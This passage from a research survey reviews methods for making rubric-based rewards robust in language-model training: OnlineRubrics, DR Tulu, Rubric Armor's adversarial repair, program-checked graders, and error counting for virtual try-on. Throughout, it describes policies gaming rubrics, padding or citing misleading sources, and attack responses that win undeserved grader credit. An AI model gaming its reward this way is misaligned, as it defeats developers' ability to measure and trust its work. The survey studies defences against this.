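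Human judgments support the main result. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, but would have agreed on only about 38% if each had independently preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time regardless of the story. The annotators therefore shared a sense of which individual stories were better, unlike the experts who compared research plans for Goel and colleagues. A check found no sign that the annotators favoured longer stories. The study did not include stories from the static-rubric policy, so it doesn't show how much of this preference came from the curriculum and pairing.

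The full method's stories were also more varied. Their score for repetition of short phrases, where lower is better, was 7.5, compared with 11.5 for the original model and 13.6 for the static rubric. Some stories from the static-rubric policy contained stray symbols mid-sentence. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model was a poor substitute because it cut the full method's FictionBench win rate to 50.5%. The penalty seems to have prevented useful changes as well as harmful ones.

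On HealthBench, the curriculum seemed to matter more than pairing. A static list of general criteria improved the score by 8.3%, the curriculum without pairing by 13.4%, and the full method by 14.6%. Rubrics written for each prompt improved it by 13.5%. The researchers suggest that a judge can score medical criteria accurately without comparing answers, because a requirement to list side effects is more concrete than a requirement to have a good plot. But they drew the general criteria partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so part of the gain may reflect how closely the criteria match the test.

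Judging is the method's main computational burden. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so each prompt needs 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are active, whereas a judge that reads the whole rubric at once needs only eight requests. The judge had only 4 billion parameters, which kept the computation manageable, and training took one to three days. Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament between answers to reduce comparisons for larger groups.

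### Writing new criteria during training

Dropout and the curriculum vary which criteria count, but neither can add a requirement that nobody thought of. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes OnlineRubrics, a method that searches the policy's answers for requirements that the rubric lacks. In one example from the paper, the rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, but both earn full marks.

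At each training step, OnlineRubrics pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the meaningful differences within each pair and turns them into new weighted criteria. It is instructed to distinguish helpful answers from ones that exploit the grading. A further step removes duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to add to the prompt's original rubric.

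Zhang and colleagues compared answers from stronger models, whereas OnlineRubrics compares the policy's answers with those of an earlier version, so it can respond to a trick for gaming the rubric once the policy starts using it. The choice of earlier version should matter. If the previous step's policy already uses the trick, the comparison may show no difference, so the original model would be a better reference for slow changes. In practice, the previous step's policy worked about as well as the original model, so the new criteria may have captured ordinary differences in quality more than gradual gaming.

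The researchers justify the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can misdirect one training update:

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|$$

Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the updates that the true reward and the rubric would produce, and the square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria are worth 10 points and the method finds 5 points' worth, the bound halves. But the argument depends on the assumptions that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, that the judge scores without error, and that each new criterion belongs in that sum. A criterion that o3-mini generates from an accidental difference would add error without reducing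 the missing weight.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts with human-written rubrics. Adding new criteria improved results by up to 8% over those rubrics alone, on tests that included AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and GPQA. It also helped on held-out prompts whose fixed rubrics contained none of the new criteria. So even human-written rubrics with 10 to 18 criteria each left out things that mattered. These results measure overall quality, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from preventing reward hacking. The method also requires eight additional answers and eight comparisons by o3-mini per prompt at every step, and the rubric to grade against is longer.

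*DR Tulu* (2025) extends evolving rubrics to *deep research*, in which a model searches the web, reads pages and writes a cited answer. The model has to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved text and attach each citation to the exact claim it supports. Rubrics written before training suit this task poorly because the important facts may be on pages that the rubric writer never saw. Criteria written during training can reflect what the policy finds. Citations also let a judge check claims against sources instead of relying only on its own knowledge, but a policy could still learn to cite pages that only appear to support its claims.

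Fan and Yoon revise the rubric between stages of training and limit the credit for each criterion to what the answer's content and supporting evidence justify. They pair each training prompt with another that differs in one relevant fact. In the bicarbonate question, the partner might change the patient's weight, so that a memorised answer would get the dose wrong. After each stage, they give more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, and they clarify ambiguous wording without changing the requirements. The added weight shifts effort from easy points to hard ones, but it also increases the influence of criteria that the policy fails because they are badly written.

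### Attacking a rubric before training

A method that learns from the policy's answers can repair a weakness in the rubric only after it appears in those answers. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find weaknesses in advance. One model writes a rubric, and an attacker then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the answer earns full marks, a quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the flaw is real and serious. If so, a repair model revises the rubric, and a reviewer accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses marks and the other valid criteria remain. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

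In a simple case, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker writes an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a check on the claim about its location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows how often each kind of rubric gave the better answer a higher score, with ties counting as half.

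| How the model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible flaws | 71.7% |
| Revised using full-mark answers without deliberate flaws | 72.8% |
| Refined by comparing strong answers, as in *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| Revised using deliberately flawed full-mark answers | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise its own rubric achieved little. The larger gain required an answer that exploited the rubric and confirmation that the answer was bad. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. But the gain depended on which model wrote and attacked the rubrics. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the default model, and only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

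Yang and colleagues then trained three policies of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,000 real user prompts. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics led in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The 7-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 11.9 points over the original model, or 4.7 points after adjusting for length. Rubrics refined with strong answers gave a raw gain of 12.3 points, which fell to 3.0 after the same adjustment. Repairing the rubrics therefore seems to have improved answers more in ways that didn't depend on length, though longer answers still accounted for much of the raw gain.

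The results on HealthBench's hard subset also suggest less reward hacking. The repaired rubrics raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's score for communication quality by 3.6 points, while those refined with strong answers lowered it by 1.5. The researchers describe this evidence as indirect because they measured finished policies instead of tracking a reference score during training. GPT-4.1 judged all the final tests and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini judged the training outputs, so the two may share some biases.

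The attack can also miss flaws, because it succeeds only if the quality judge finds that a flaw substantially harms the answer. A correct answer with three unnecessary paragraphs might not qualify, so repairs may do more against factual errors than against padding. The same model also does everything except mark the answers, so it may overlook the same flaws that it left out of the rubric. Each round takes several model calls per prompt, but developers run the process only once and can reuse the finished rubrics. The process stopped early for more than half of the prompts because three rounds in a row produced no accepted revision.

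### Checking criteria with code

Repairing a rubric does not stop a judge from misapplying it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, the Huawei team used a program instead of the judge to decide criteria that concerned a definite value. About 61% of the criteria in their grader's training data were of this kind. A model still has to extract the value from the answer, and a judge marks the remaining criteria.

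To test the grader, the team wrote 1,000 abnormal responses of four kinds, 250 of each. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were irrelevant, some were wrong but plausible, and some were deliberate attacks on the grader. The table shows how often each version of the grader gave undeserved credit, and its accuracy on ordinary responses.

| Grader | Ordinary responses (accuracy) | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Attack |
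|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 95.0% | 11.5% | 1.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Without program checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Able to see the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Able to see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

The four graders look almost identical on ordinary responses. Their differences appear only on unusual ones, which a policy is likely to produce once it starts exploiting a grader. Accuracy on a normal test set is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a grader will be in training.

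Seeing the correct values made the grader worse because, like the judges in medical training, it could fill in what the response had left out. Hiding the answer works for criteria about a number or a position, but it is harder to do for criteria about whether an explanation is sound, since the judge needs to know what a sound explanation contains.

The grader was still vulnerable to attacks when it used program checks. In the full version, attacks won undeserved credit on 21.4% of the criteria with a program check and 13.7% of those left to the judge. The program applies a fixed rule, but an attack can still mislead the model that extracts the value to be checked. The audit used fixed responses, so it doesn't show how much the checks alone changed the trained policy.

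The method's gains over pass/fail training came from all its changes together, and the team reported results from the best checkpoint of each run. Performance on many tests held up for longer with the method, while pass/fail training often levelled off or declined. The method also needed a grader, which the team trained on about 18,000 examples marked by leading models. That training raised the grader's agreement with those models from 71.7% to 95.0% of criteria, so part of the method's gains may come from the better grader.

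### Counting errors instead of merits

Most rubrics reward an answer for what it contains, so another remedy is to score it by its errors instead. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph so that a person appears to wear a different garment. Many results are acceptable, because cloth can hang in different ways, but a wrong sleeve length or an altered face is plainly a mistake.

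The first version had the judge list every error and label it minor or major, and a formula turned the list into a score. The scores were too unstable for training because the judge could find no errors in one image and 17 in a nearly identical one. The version that worked tells the judge to count errors silently and give only a score from 0 to 1 for each of five aspects, such as realism and lighting, with a short summary. Serious errors push the score towards zero. A final step rescales the scores within each group.

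The team trained a 12-billion-parameter image model with several rewards, using GPT-5-mini as the training judge. GPT-5 counted weighted errors in the results, so lower scores are better.

| Training reward | Garment photographed flat | Garment photographed on a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

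Error counting beat the rubric in both settings, but a single overall score beat it by nearly as much. The rubric may have been unusually weak here because the task has no reference answer; missing references also made rubrics worse in the medical experiments. With garments photographed on a person, training with the rubric left slightly more errors than no training.

The measure in the table also resembles the reward that did best on it. To check the measure, Ikezogwo and colleagues had people rank eight images in each of 25 groups. Error counts matched people's favourite image 60% of the time, compared with 30% for the other two scoring methods. The researchers did not ask people to compare images from the trained models. Each training run lasted only 60 steps, probably too few to show the late declines seen in rubric training.

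Error counting needed 12 judge requests for a group of 12 images. The paper reports 24 requests for the rubric method, but that assumes a new rubric for every image. Writing one rubric per prompt would reduce the total to 13.

The method would need changes before it could work for written answers, because a model could avoid errors by leaving things out. A virtual try-on model can't do this, since it must produce a complete picture. A medical answer that only advises the patient to see a doctor contains few false claims, and a reward based on errors alone might favour it over a detailed answer with one small mistake. The judge would have to count missing information as an error, and to do that reliably it would again need some list of what the answer should contain.
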